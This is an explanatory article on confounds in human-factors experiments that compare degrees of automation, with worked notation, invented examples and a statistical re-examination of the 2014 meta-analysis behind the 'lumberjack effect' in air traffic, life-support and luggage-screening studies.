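# Confounds in Experiments on the Degree of Automation

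## What does a degree-of-automation experiment compare, and what counts as a confound?

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines. A long-standing practical question in the field is how much of a job to automate when the machine will sometimes get it wrong. Autopilots, medical pumps and air traffic control software all leave a person to watch the machine and step in. In a degree-of-automation experiment, volunteers, usually students, do a simulated job in a laboratory with an automated aid that occasionally fails. Some get an aid that does a little of the job, and others get one that does most of it. The researchers compare how well the groups do while the aid works, and how well they catch and repair its failures.

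### Stages, levels and degree

The vocabulary comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a task into four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out. The stage of automation is the function the machine takes over, and the level is how much of that function it performs, from none to all. The degree of automation combines the two, and rises when the machine covers later stages or does more within a stage.

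In air traffic control, for example, a controller watches aircraft on a radar map and has to keep any two of them from coming too close. The simplest aid highlights pairs of aircraft that fly at the same altitude on converging paths, and leaves the controller to judge whether they will conflict and what to do about it. A more ambitious aid also proposes a solution, such as a climb of 1,000 feet for one of the two. The most ambitious one sends the climb instruction itself. Each aid includes most of what the previous one does, so the three fall into a clear order, but nobody has a scale for comparing the size of the steps between them. There is also no obvious way to rank an aid that analyses everything and selects nothing against one that analyses little and selects a bit.

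Most experiments of this kind use the same few measures. Routine performance is how well the operator and machine together do the task while the automation works as intended. Failure performance is how well the operator detects and handles the automation's errors or stoppages. Return-to-manual performance is how well the operator does by hand what the automation did not do. Workload is the demand the task places on the operator, which researchers measure with ratings or with performance on a second task. Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of the task's current state and where it is heading, which researchers can test with questions such as how many aircraft the operator is controlling right now. The lumberjack effect is the claim that more automation improves routine performance and worsens failure performance. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments did much to establish it.

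Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, compared the two ends of the air traffic example. Half of their 204 students worked with an aid that coloured every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude. The other half worked with an aid that resolved conflicts by ordering one aircraft to climb. Thirty conflicts came up over three half-hour sessions, and both aids missed the same six. Students with the resolving aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts their aid missed, but they resolved a similar share of them, with no significant difference between the groups.

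Whether the higher degree of automation added those 12.1 seconds depends on what else differed between the groups. Both had the same traffic and the same number of misses, but only one group's screen showed coloured pairs. The amount of manual work also differed. Students with the highlighting aid had thirty conflicts to resolve by hand, while students with the resolving aid had six.

### Differences between people and differences between conditions

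A confound is a difference between conditions, other than the one under study, that could produce the result. In an example from *5.1 Experiment Basics* (Price, Jhangiani and colleagues, 2017), people in a good mood score higher on a memory test than people in a bad mood, but they also have higher IQs, so either difference could explain the scores. The usual protection is random assignment, which, with enough participants, spreads intelligence, age and skill about evenly across the groups.

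Random assignment doesn't remove differences that researchers build into the conditions. If the resolving aid also hides the altitude read-outs, everyone who gets the aid also loses the read-outs. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026) studies this problem for experiments whose treatments are texts, images or videos. In one of its examples, people watched one of four videos of a crime, with black or white actors as victim and perpetrator. The researchers wanted to measure the effect of race, but two videos can differ in many other ways. They therefore had the videos professionally produced, with the location and other details fixed. In such experiments, confounding enters through the treatments rather than through the people who receive them. Automation experiments have the same structure, with software as the treatment.

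Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe a subtler confound. When a survey calls a country a democracy, respondents also change their beliefs about where the country is, so a difference in their support for attacking it may not come from its being a democracy. They found any awareness of this problem in only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed. Similarly, an operator who learns that an aid resolves conflicts unassisted may assume that engineers would allow this only for a very good aid, and so expect fewer errors. Participants in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues trusted the resolving aid more, by nearly one standard deviation, although both aids missed the same six conflicts. The ratings alone do not show whether the description of the aid led participants to expect fewer errors or their trust grew from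 watching it work.

Statisticians often use "confounder" more narrowly. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) reserves the word for a covariate that exists before the exposure and belongs to some minimal set of covariates whose control removes the bias. By that definition, a properly randomised automation experiment has no confounders, because chance alone decides who gets which aid. The experiment gives a sound estimate of the effect of one aid, as built, compared with another, as built. The problem arises when somebody calls that difference "the effect of more automation". Here, "confound" has the experimenter's meaning of a difference between conditions.

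Epidemiologists would call the labelling problem a violation of "consistency", which Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) list among the assumptions behind any causal estimate in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*. Consistency requires the exposure to be defined well enough that each person has one potential outcome at each level of it. "High automation" does not meet this requirement if one laboratory's version hides the raw data and another's displays them. Averaging the two laboratories' results would then combine two different treatments.

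### An outcome with four arguments

Some notation helps to keep the differences apart. Write the outcome as Y(d, r, s, w). Y is an average result, say the percentage of automation failures that operators catch. The four arguments are the degree of automation d, the reliability of the aid r, the display content s and the task demands w. A 1 marks the setting in the more automated condition and a 0 the setting in the less automated one. A bundled comparison, in which everything changes at once, measures

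Y(d1, r1, s1, w1) − Y(d0, r0, s0, w0).

A clean comparison changes only the first argument and measures

Y(d1, r, s, w) − Y(d0, r, s, w),

with the same r, s and w in both terms. Two settings for each of four factors make sixteen possible conditions, and a bundled experiment observes two of them. On paper one can always break the bundled difference into four single steps, for instance by changing w first, then s, then r, then d. But the three conditions in between have no data, and there are 24 orders in which to take the steps.

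A real study can be far from the clean version. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) built a simulator for 14 professional controllers. At the high automation level, the software dealt with predicted conflicts and deviations by itself, while at the low level the controllers had to act, which is a difference in d. The low level also differed in s because it highlighted aircraft that the controller had not looked at for a while and showed a display of landing separations that the high level hid. It differed in w because it enlarged the sector and put questions about the traffic on the screen.

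All this was deliberate, because the low level was meant to re-engage a drowsy controller. The system could switch to it when brain recordings indicated low vigilance. Sessions with the switching enabled had an average vigilance score of 0.51, against 0.42 in sessions fixed at high automation. That result is good as a test of the whole package but nearly useless as evidence about lower automation, since a pop-up question might wake a controller up regardless of who resolves the conflicts.

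Time can also be part of the bundle. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, a 2026 air traffic study, adds a conflict solver and other support tools to the controller's usual display in its high-automation phases. The traffic stays dense throughout, which holds one part of w constant. But the session runs through eight minutes of high automation, eight of low, and then eight of high with malfunctions. Malfunctions therefore occur only after the controllers have worked for sixteen minutes, and only under high automation, so the design allows no comparison with malfunctions under low automation.

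A perfectly clean comparison may not exist. Ben-Michael and Branson face this problem with text attributes such as profanity, which nobody can change while holding everything else about the text fixed. They therefore define the attribute's effect relative to a list of other features. In automation experiments, reliability, display content and task demands form such a list. A comparison can be clean with respect to those three, but the estimate still includes the effects of any differences not on the list. Failure type is one obvious omission. An aid that stays silent about a conflict and an aid that gives a wrong instruction fail in different ways even if they fail equally often, and a fuller notation would include failure type as a separate argument.

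Whether r is equal can also depend on which errors are counted. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the two aids were equally reliable by a count of misses, since each handled 24 of 30 conflicts, but not by a count of false alarms. The highlighting aid also coloured the eighteen near-misses, pairs that would pass close by without breaking the separation rule, so no more than about 57% of the coloured pairs were real conflicts. This was not a malfunction, because the researchers told participants that a coloured pair was not necessarily a conflict.

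### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups of air traffic controllers handle the same traffic. The first group has an aid that highlights pairs of aircraft that may conflict, and the raw data (altitudes and projected paths) stay in full view. The second group has an aid that proposes solutions, and the raw data are hidden. Both aids miss one conflict in ten, and both groups enter every instruction by hand. The first group catches 80% of the missed conflicts and the second catches 60%. The 20-percentage-point difference in failure detection could come from the move from highlighting to proposing, from hiding the raw data, or from both.

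A third group could get the proposing aid with the raw data left on the screen. If that group catches 72%, hiding the data accounts for 12 of the 20 points (72 minus 60), and the degree of automation accounts for the other 8 (80 minus 72). The lumberjack effect is still present in this example, but at 40% of its apparent size.

A fourth group makes the picture less tidy. It gets the highlighting aid without the raw data and catches 74%.

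| Invented detection rates | Raw data shown | Raw data hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Aid highlights pairs | 80% | 74% |
| Aid proposes a solution | 72% | 60% |

Hiding the data lowers the score by 6 points in the top row and 12 in the bottom row. The higher degree of automation lowers it by 8 points in the left column and 14 in the right. Depending on which change comes first, the same 20-point gap therefore splits into 12 points for hiding the data and 8 for the higher degree of automation, or into 6 and 14, and both splits are valid. The two factors interact, since losing the raw data hurts more when the aid is also making the decisions. An experimenter who wants a single figure for the degree of automation has to say which display it applies to. With three groups, the experimenter would have missed the interaction and the 12-and-8 split would have looked final.

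### Confounds and mediators

Removing an unwanted difference between conditions is the wrong remedy when the difference is a mediator, a change that the manipulation causes and through which it produces its effect. If more automation makes operators idle, and idle operators miss failures, then idleness is part of how automation causes missed failures. An experiment that prevents the idleness leaves out part of the effect it was meant to measure.

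Reliability is easy to separate from the degree of automation. Engineers can build either a highlighting aid or a resolving aid that misses one conflict in five or one in fifty. Parasuraman and colleagues list reliability as a criterion for judging a design, separate from the type and level of automation. If the more automated aid in an experiment is also more reliable, reliability is a confound, and the researchers can remove it by making the two aids equally reliable.

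Relief from work is harder to equalise, because an aid that resolves conflicts is meant to leave its operator with fewer to resolve. To give both groups of students thirty conflicts to resolve by hand, Griffiths and colleagues would have had to take 24 back from the resolving aid, which would then no longer resolve anything. They could instead have filled the spare time with another duty. That would equalise the amount of work but not the kind, and the new duty might draw attention away from the conflicts that the aid missed.

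The letter w therefore covers both the settings that the researchers choose and the work that the automation removes. The settings are traffic density, sector size and extra duties, and they are confounds when they differ between conditions. The removal of work is a consequence of d. A clean comparison keeps the settings the same and lets the automation reduce the work.

Lower engagement may count as part of the relief from work that automation provides. Griffiths and colleagues describe a route in which a higher degree of automation leaves operators with too little to do, so they process the automated task less actively, and their awareness and recovery suffer. Consistent with this, the highlighting group rated their engagement somewhat higher, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Whether engagement mediates the effect is a separate, empirical question.

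A rough test for a confound is whether researchers could hold the factor constant across both conditions without changing either degree of automation. Reliability easily passes this test, but relief from work fails it, at least when the automation carries out actions. Display content falls in between, because raw data can stay on the screen beside a recommendation, but a highlighting aid can't work without highlights.

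Mistaking a mediator for a confound also distorts the analysis. *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect*, a paper from epidemiology, notes that confounders are commonly confused with mediators, and that investigators usually adjust for whatever is associated with both exposure and outcome. Rated engagement could easily fit that description in an automation experiment. If automation lowers engagement, entering engagement as a covariate removes part of automation's real effect, so a smaller estimate does not show that the original effect was partly an artefact. The adjustment may also introduce bias, because engagement was not randomly assigned, and people who are alert or good at the task could be both more engaged and quicker to notice a failure.

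### Total and direct effects

The total effect of automation is how much the outcome changes when the automation changes and everything downstream can change in response. A direct effect is how much the outcome changes when some intermediate step is held fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates the difference with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The total effect measures how much the drug helps patients who take aspirin as they choose. Deciding whether doctors should encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment requires the drug's effect at a given dose of aspirin.

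With M(d) for the relief from work that a degree of automation d brings about, and with reliability, display and traffic fixed, the total effect is

Y(d1, M(d1)) − Y(d0, M(d0)),

and the direct effect with relief held at some chosen amount m is

Y(d1, m) − Y(d0, m).

Pearl calls the second quantity a controlled direct effect. In the invented example, the total effect with raw data on the screen was 8 points. Suppose that the proposing aid also spares controllers the effort of thinking up solutions, and that the experimenters add a small extra duty to bring their workload back up. If the gap then shrinks to 3 points, the direct effect at that workload is 3 points. According to Igelström and colleagues, the other 5 points can be attributed to the reduced workload only if the automation and the mediator (here, workload) do not interact and nothing confounds the link between mediator and outcome.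 Two factors of this sort can interact, as they did in the invented table.

A designer will often want the total effect of more automation, including any effect of controllers having less to do. If controllers miss more failures after the aid is installed, those misses matter even if idleness caused them. But researchers have to measure the total effect in a setting like the one the designer has in mind. If the service plans to use the aid to give each controller more aircraft, controllers will not keep the freed time. The relevant comparison is then between more automation with more traffic and less automation with less traffic. This comparison changes two things at once, but it is appropriate because those are the designer's two options.

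A theorist is more likely to want the direct effect. For example, a theorist might propose that people remember a situation better when they have chosen the action themselves, apart from any effect of how busy they are. The total effect cannot test this, because it mixes the loss of choice with the loss of work. Pearl illustrates a further reason with a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill's total effect depends on how likely the women were to become pregnant. Its direct effect is a stable biological relationship that carries over from one population to another. Similarly, the effect of losing the choice should generalize better between control rooms than the total effect, which depends on how much spare time each room leaves. A theorist whose theory is about idleness would instead want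 the part of the effect that comes from the reduced workload.

That part is hard to isolate. Doing so in the strict sense would require knowing how much relief each operator would have experienced under the other aid. Pearl points out that an experiment with two separate groups cannot show this, however well the researchers randomise, because they would have to test the same people twice. Estimating the controlled version requires only an experiment that randomises both the automation and the mediator. Researchers can randomise extra duties, but they cannot randomise engagement directly. They have to raise or lower it with instructions, incentives or added tasks, any of which may also change something else.

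## What did the pooled evidence find, and how much data supports each finding?

Most of the confidence in the lumberjack effect comes from the 2014 meta-analysis, which Griffiths and colleagues still cited in 2025 as the evidence for the effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, including three of the meta-analysis's four authors, replied to critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They recall that each study had to vary the degree of automation, measure performance on the automated task, and measure either failure performance or situation awareness. The rule printed in 2014 was looser, requiring two degrees of automation and one relevant performance measure. Five of the 18 experiments contributed no result on either failure performance or situation awareness.

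Neither version of the rule required the conditions to match in reliability, display content or task demands. The team defined "more automation" with all other factors held equal, but they did not screen experiments for this. When an experiment changed other factors along with the degree of automation, that confound therefore carried into the averages, and adding more studies with the same confound would not remove it.

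### From experiments to a rank correlation

A conventional meta-analysis averages effect sizes, but few of the original papers reported them, so the team used ranks instead. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, giving any fully manual condition a rank of zero. They then ranked the same conditions on each outcome, treating two conditions as tied unless the original paper reported a significant difference between them at the 5% level.

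To relate the two rankings, the team used Kendall's tau, a correlation that works by comparing conditions in pairs. A pair is concordant if the condition with more automation also scores higher on the outcome, and discordant if it scores lower. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs, N pairs in all and U pairs that are not tied on the outcome,

τ = (C − D) / √(N × U).

Tau is 1 if every step up in automation raises the outcome and −1 if every step lowers it.

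In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), for example, engineering students in Berlin supervised a simulated life-support system and repaired its faults. One aid diagnosed the fault, a second also listed the necessary actions, and a third also carried them out once the student agreed. Fourteen students worked with each aid. All of them managed a block of faults by hand at the start of the session and an equivalent block at the end. Between the two blocks, the groups using the first two aids got better at keeping the oxygen level in range, while the third group got slightly worse.

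For return-to-manual performance, then, the first two aids tie and the third comes last. Of the three possible pairs, one is tied and two are discordant:

τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −0.82.

That agrees with the value in the meta-analysis. The team calculated tau the same way for every experiment and outcome, averaged the taus for each outcome, and used a t test to check whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

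This procedure discards information about effect size and sample size. An experiment with two conditions can score only −1, 0 or 1, so a difference that barely reaches significance counts as much as a very large one. A zero may mean that automation had no effect or that the experiment had too few participants to detect one. Each experiment has the same weight, whatever its size. The team acknowledged that the coarse coding might have led them to underestimate the trends, and Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, have "lingering questions" about whether the ranking method can support conclusions about degree at all. An average tau also doesn't show how large an effect is in seconds or missed failures.

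### The averages

| Outcome | Mean tau | Experiments | One-tailed p, as published | Two-tailed p, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 0.51 | 16 | .0005 | .001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | −0.34 | 9 | .031 | .06 |
| Subjective workload | −0.24 | 12 | .056 | .23 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 | .049 | .10 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 0.29 | 8 | .042 | .08 |

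The p-value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero if the true average were zero. A one-tailed test counts only deviations in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value. This is fair if nobody would take the opposite result seriously, but such a result had already been reported. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which students recovered better after working with an aid that acted by itself than with one that only recommended actions, although they add that practice effects and unequal time pressure made the result hard to interpret. Two-tailed tests are therefore safer, and under them only the routine result falls below the usual 5% threshold.

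The result for routine performance is well supported. Twelve of the sixteen taus are positive, three are zero and one is negative. The average stays between 0.48 and 0.60 when any single experiment is left out. The measure combines the operator's performance with the machine's, so part of the benefit may come from the machine doing its share of the task well.

The workload result is much weaker than it looks in print, because its published p-value is wrong. The published t value of −1.284 can be reproduced from the twelve taus, but with twelve experiments it gives a one-tailed p of .11, about twice the printed .056. The two-tailed value seems to have been halved twice instead of once. The result also misses the table's critical value of −1.363, which is for a lenient 10% one-tailed threshold. Six experiments found lower workload with more automation, four found no difference and two found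 clearly higher workload. The common claim that more automation lowers workload may still be true of many systems, but this average is poor evidence for it.

Better performance on the second task suggests lower workload. Three of the eight experiments found that this performance improved with more automation, and five found no difference. Only three experiments measured it after the automation broke down, and all three found no difference.

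### Nine experiments on recovery

The claim that more automation worsens recovery depends on nine taus. Mica Endsley, who did much of the early work on situation awareness, is an author of four of the experiments. Raja Parasuraman, first author of the model of stages and levels, is an author of three. The other two come from Dietrich Manzey's laboratory in Berlin.

| Research group | Return-to-manual taus | Group mean |
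|---|---|---|
| Endsley and co-authors | −0.837, −0.408, 0, 0.025 | −0.31 |
| Parasuraman and co-authors | −0.333, 0, 0.333 | 0 |
| Manzey's laboratory | −1, −0.816 | −0.91 |

These nine values have a mean of −0.337 and a standard deviation of 0.465. The standard error is therefore 0.155 and t is −2.18, the same as the published figure. The p-value is .031 one-tailed and .061 two-tailed. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.69 to 0.02, so the data are consistent with anything from a strong decline in recovery to practically none.

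With so few values, single experiments matter. The average shrinks to −0.25 without the Berlin experiment that scored −1, and grows to −0.42 without the one that scored 0.333. For four of the nine, removing that experiment alone pushes even the one-tailed p above .05:

| Tau of the experiment left out | Mean of the other eight | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.25 | .065 |
| −0.837 | −0.27 | .066 |
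| −0.816 | −0.28 | .065 |
| −0.408 | −0.33 | .052 |

The t test also assumes that the nine experiments are independent. Experiments from one group tend to share a simulator, training methods and a way of ending the automation, so the number of independent sources of evidence may be closer to three than nine. Results also differ between groups. Parasuraman's three experiments average exactly zero, while the two from Berlin average −0.91. Without the Berlin pair, the mean of the other seven is −0.17, with a one-tailed p of .14.

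The decline may still be real. Five of the nine taus are negative, three of them strongly, and only one is more than trivially positive. But the result is only suggestive and comes from a small set of related experiments, so the team's claim that the data "fairly conclusively" confirm the lumberjack hypothesis is too strong for this half of it.

The team's second argument rests on comparing the two outcomes within each experiment. Of the eight experiments with a tau for both routine and return-to-manual performance, seven have a higher tau for routine performance, and in the eighth both are zero. A trade-off would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if more automation improved routine performance and had no effect on recovery. Two of the seven fit the second explanation, with routine taus around 0.6 and return-to-manual taus of about zero. In another, both taus are positive. Only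 four of the eight experiments show the whole lumberjack effect, with routine performance rising and return-to-manual performance falling.

### The boundary between information and action

Besides the overall trend, the team reported that the damage is concentrated at the step from aids that highlight or diagnose to aids that select an action. They concluded that operators become much more vulnerable to failures at that step. They attributed this to the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they read. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery matters.

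The support for this is a comparison within the meta-analysis. Six of the 18 experiments varied automation across the boundary. In those six, according to the team, the mean tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance, both more extreme than in the full set. (The six routine values in the published table actually average 0.74, which would make the routine contrast slightly larger.)

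The −0.90 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it comes from only the two experiments of the six that have a return-to-manual value, the Berlin pair. Their taus of −1 and −0.816 average −0.908.

Neither Berlin experiment places the problem at the boundary between diagnosing and recommending actions. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students whose aid recommended actions recovered as well as students whose aid only diagnosed. The decline began one stage later, with the aid that carried the actions out, and the researchers called the indications of it "weak". These indications appeared in how long oxygen stayed out of range, when the researchers pooled the two less automated groups, but not in the speed or accuracy of diagnosis.

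The other Berlin experiment compared an aid that diagnosed faults with one that also carried out the repair, so it skipped the stage of recommending actions. Each of its 32 students worked one session by day and one at night, the latter after more than 20 hours awake. Students with the more automated aid had more trouble returning to manual work at night than by day, unlike those with the diagnostic aid. The interaction behind this pattern had a p-value of .05 for the time taken to identify faults and did not reach significance for keeping oxygen in range. In the meta-analysis, this pattern was scored −1, the lowest possible score.

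Taken at face value, the two experiments suggest a boundary between recommending actions and carrying them out, but one experiment with 14 people per group is weak evidence for this too.

The team's boundary has better support from experiments not included in the −0.90 figure. Manzey and colleagues summarise two of them, one with pilots diagnosing ice on an aircraft and one with a simulated command-and-control task. In both, wrong information from the aid did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the situation. In the second, the harm was greatest when the aid made one specific recommendation. Following bad advice falls outside the meta-analysis's return-to-manual measure, which was defined as recovery from a complete breakdown.

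*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment in which operators moved a robot arm either with a guidance line on the screen or with an autopilot that followed the line. When wrong coordinates led the line towards a table, the operators with the autopilot did worse, while the failure had little effect on those with only the line. The team included this experiment in the 18 but did not list it among the six, although it crossed from supporting information to supporting action. Because the autopilot both chose the path and steered, the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the worse performance.

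### What counted as lost awareness

The team accepted direct tests and questionnaires as measures of situation awareness. They also counted errors of omission, in which the operator fails to respond to a problem because the automation gave no proper alert, and errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness.

Both are failures to detect and handle an automation error, so they count as failure performance under the definitions used here. Counting them as awareness weakens the claim that lost awareness explains poor recovery, because the awareness score then partly measures how well people handle failures. The team noted that the two experiments with the strongest trade-off also had relatively large losses of awareness. One of these was the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, where the awareness score appears to come from errors of commission.

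In that experiment the aid gave one wrong diagnosis late in the session. It misled 43% of the students with the diagnostic aid, 50% of those whose aid also recommended actions and 36% of those with the most automated aid. These differences were nowhere near significant. Of the 14 students in the manual group, who had no aid to mislead them, one misdiagnosed the same fault. Ranked by the team's rules, the manual condition comes out best and the three aids tie. Three of the six pairs are discordant and three are tied, which gives

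τ = (0 − 3) / √(6 × 3) = −0.71,

and this is the published score for awareness. It therefore reflects the difference between having an aid and having none. Among the three aids there is no relation with degree at all. If this experiment scored zero instead, the average for situation awareness would drop from −0.29 to −0.23 and its one-tailed p would rise to about .09.

The same ranking of manual conditions may affect other entries, including some routine ones, because a tau that includes a manual condition mixes the effect of having automation with the effect of having more of it.

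An operator who follows wrong advice may also still be aware of the relevant data. Of the 18 students misled by the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to show it was wrong. They may have noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, or they may have looked at the readings without taking them in. Only the second explanation resembles a loss of awareness. Wickens later described the effect on awareness as weak but significant, and added that its correlation with failure performance does not necessarily mean that one causes the other.

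### Searching for moderators

If the effect depended on how experiments were set up, it should be larger in some kinds of experiment than in others. The team compared experiments by how clearly the display showed the state of the automated process, how many tasks the operator had at once, and whether the participants were experts. None of these made a visible difference to the trade-off. The team also looked at training, but only practice time varied systematically, and it tends to depend on how difficult the task is.

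These null results are weak evidence because the groups compared are so small. Four of the 18 experiments gave operators a single task, and only three of those measured recovery. The return-to-manual taus in those three average −0.41, compared with −0.30 in the six experiments with several tasks. Individual values in both groups range from about zero or above to below −0.8, so a real difference of moderate size could easily go undetected.

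Even less data supports the comparison by expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning list the four experiments that did not use students. Only one of them, with air traffic controllers, has a return-to-manual value, and it is zero. The test of whether expertise affects recovery therefore compared one experiment with eight that used students. In their later reply, Wickens and colleagues accept that the shortage of real operators in complex settings was an "obvious drawback" of the meta-analysis.

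The team was especially careful about displays. They had expected that a clear picture of what the automation is doing would help people recover from its failures, and they were reluctant to conclude otherwise from a comparison with such low statistical power. The same caution applies to the other moderators. Searching across 18 experiments that differ in many ways at once is a poor substitute for varying the display or the number of tasks within one experiment.

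### Later meta-analyses

No updated meta-analysis of the degree of automation seems to have appeared since 2014, though newer ones cover related questions. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pools studies of cars that partly drive themselves while the driver supervises. It examines workload, where drivers look and how much they turn to other activities, so its results concern supervision rather than recovery after a failure.

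The dataset on situation awareness is much larger. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combines 265 effect sizes from 87 studies and reports a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. This association makes it more plausible that a loss of awareness would hurt recovery, but it doesn't show whether a higher degree of automation causes such a loss. The pooled evidence on that question is still the eleven taus from 2014.

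## Do the effects hold when reliability is varied separately?

The best-supported result in the 2014 meta-analysis, that more automation improves routine performance, is also the one that unequal reliability could most easily produce. Reliability is the share of cases the automation handles correctly, and designers have good reason to make some aids more reliable than others. Software that sends instructions to aircraft has to be very accurate, but an aid that only highlights possible conflicts can be wrong fairly often because a person looks at each one. An experiment that copies this arrangement raises reliability along with the degree of automation. The difference in accuracy can be larger still when a study compares an almost perfect aid with students who work by hand and make many mistakes.

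### How the machine's accuracy enters the score

Let r be the reliability of the machine and q the share of its failures that the operator puts right. The joint score of operator and machine is then

J = r + (1 − r) × q.

In a hypothetical example, the machine handles 95% of cases correctly and the operator corrects 40% of the rest, so their joint score is 95% + 5% × 0.40 = 97%. If people working by hand handle 85% of cases correctly, automation seems to add 12 points. But the machine would score 95% without an operator, so 10 of those points come from its own accuracy and only 2 from the operator's corrections.

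The joint score also barely reflects how badly the operators are doing. They handle 85% of cases correctly by hand but only 40% of the cases the machine leaves to them. Eliminating that 45-point gap would raise the joint score only from 97% to 99.25%.

Comparing two aids takes one more term. An aid that acts needs no help with the cases it gets right, but an aid that only informs needs an operator who acts on correct information, and operators sometimes don't. With c for the share of the machine's correct outputs that end in the correct action,

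J = r × c + (1 − r) × q.

Let c be routine performance and q be failure performance. Suppose c = 1 and q = 0.40 with the acting aid, and c = 0.93 and q = 0.60 with the informing aid. These invented figures assume the full lumberjack effect, since performance is better with the acting aid when the machine is right and worse when it is wrong.

| Invented joint scores | Reliability 60% | Reliability 80% | Reliability 95% |
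|---|---|---|---|
| Aid informs | 79.8% | 86.4% | 91.4% |
| Aid acts | 76.0% | 88.0% | 97.0% |

When both aids are 95% reliable, the acting aid leads by less than six points. An experimenter who compared an acting aid at 95% with an informing aid at 80% would find a lead of nearly eleven points. When both are 60% reliable, the informing aid is ahead, and the two perform equally well at a reliability of about 74%.

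The operators behave identically in all three columns, because c and q never change. The acting aid's lead still shrinks and then reverses, only because failures become more common. So an interaction between degree and reliability in a joint score is not evidence that reliability changes what operators do. To test whether it does, researchers have to score the cases the machine got right separately from the cases it got wrong.

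A further problem is that conditions at 50% or 60% reliability probably test aids that a sensible operator would switch off. In the invented example, both aids need to be right about 75% of the time before the team matches manual work. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, reports that earlier meta-analyses put the boundary between aids that help and aids that interfere at 70%, but cautions that this figure is an average over very different studies.

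### Performance when the aid is wrong

In a command-and-control study summarised by Manzey and colleagues, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 participants decide which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. Participants used either an aid that organised the information or one of three aids that recommended decisions, with reliability fixed at 80% or 60%. Correct output sped up decisions compared with working by hand. At 80% reliability, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong output from the information aid did, which is the extra harm mentioned earlier. At 60%, wrong output harmed performance with both kinds of aid.

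The degree of automation therefore mattered at a fixed reliability of 80%, which is good evidence that unequal reliability does not explain the whole drop in performance when automation fails. But the information aid lost its advantage when reliability fell. Reduced reliance on the poorer aids does not easily explain this, because people who ignore an aid should not suffer from its mistakes. The experiment was also small, and an interaction takes more participants to establish than a simple difference.

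"Unreliable" can also describe a single trial, which makes some designs look more crossed than they are. Textor (2020), in *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults' Performance*, had younger and older adults dispatch taxis with three aids. One analysed information, and the other two provided a medium and a high degree of decision support. Textor compared trials where the aid was right with those where it was wrong, at low and high workload. This compares c with q in the notation above, but does not show what happens when an aid fails more often.

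Both age groups were less accurate when the advice was wrong, but only at low workload. Textor describes this drop as the lumberjack effect, but that effect requires the drop to grow as the degree of automation increases. The drop alone shows only that wrong advice is worse than right advice, which should hold at any degree of automation.

The workload result also fits poorly with Textor's own reasoning. Pak and colleagues had earlier found no drop in older adults' performance when their aid failed. Textor suggested that the constantly low workload in that study might have made recovery too easy, but then found that performance dropped after a failure at low workload and not at high workload.

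### Scores that mix right and wrong cases

*The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (Liechty, 2019) found that less automation helped more in a luggage-screening task. Sixty participants looked at X-ray images of bags, decided whether each contained a knife, and stopped the bag or passed it. They did this unaided, with an aid that pointed to a location in the bag, and with an aid that advised "stop" or "pass". The aids were right 90% of the time in one experiment and 60% in the other.

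Liechty scored sensitivity, or d′, which measures how well people tell bags with knives from bags without, apart from any general tendency to stop bags:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate),

where Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. At 90% reliability both aids raised sensitivity, and the location aid raised it more. Liechty notes that earlier research on luggage screening had found the same order. At 60% reliability the benefit disappeared.

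Liechty varied how long each image stayed on the screen, from a quarter of a second to three seconds, and so could also separate the speed at which people took in information from the accuracy they eventually reached. The location aid raised the eventual accuracy above the unaided level without changing the speed. Liechty suggests the aid let people check their decision within a small part of the image.

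As Liechty points out, these results conflict with the lumberjack effect's prediction for routine performance. When both aids were 90% reliable, the one that covered the later stage gave the smaller benefit. The results provide little evidence about the prediction for performance when automation fails, because d′ combines bags on which the aid was right with bags on which it was wrong. The comparison between 90% and 60% reliability is also between two separate experiments, which is weaker than random assignment within one.

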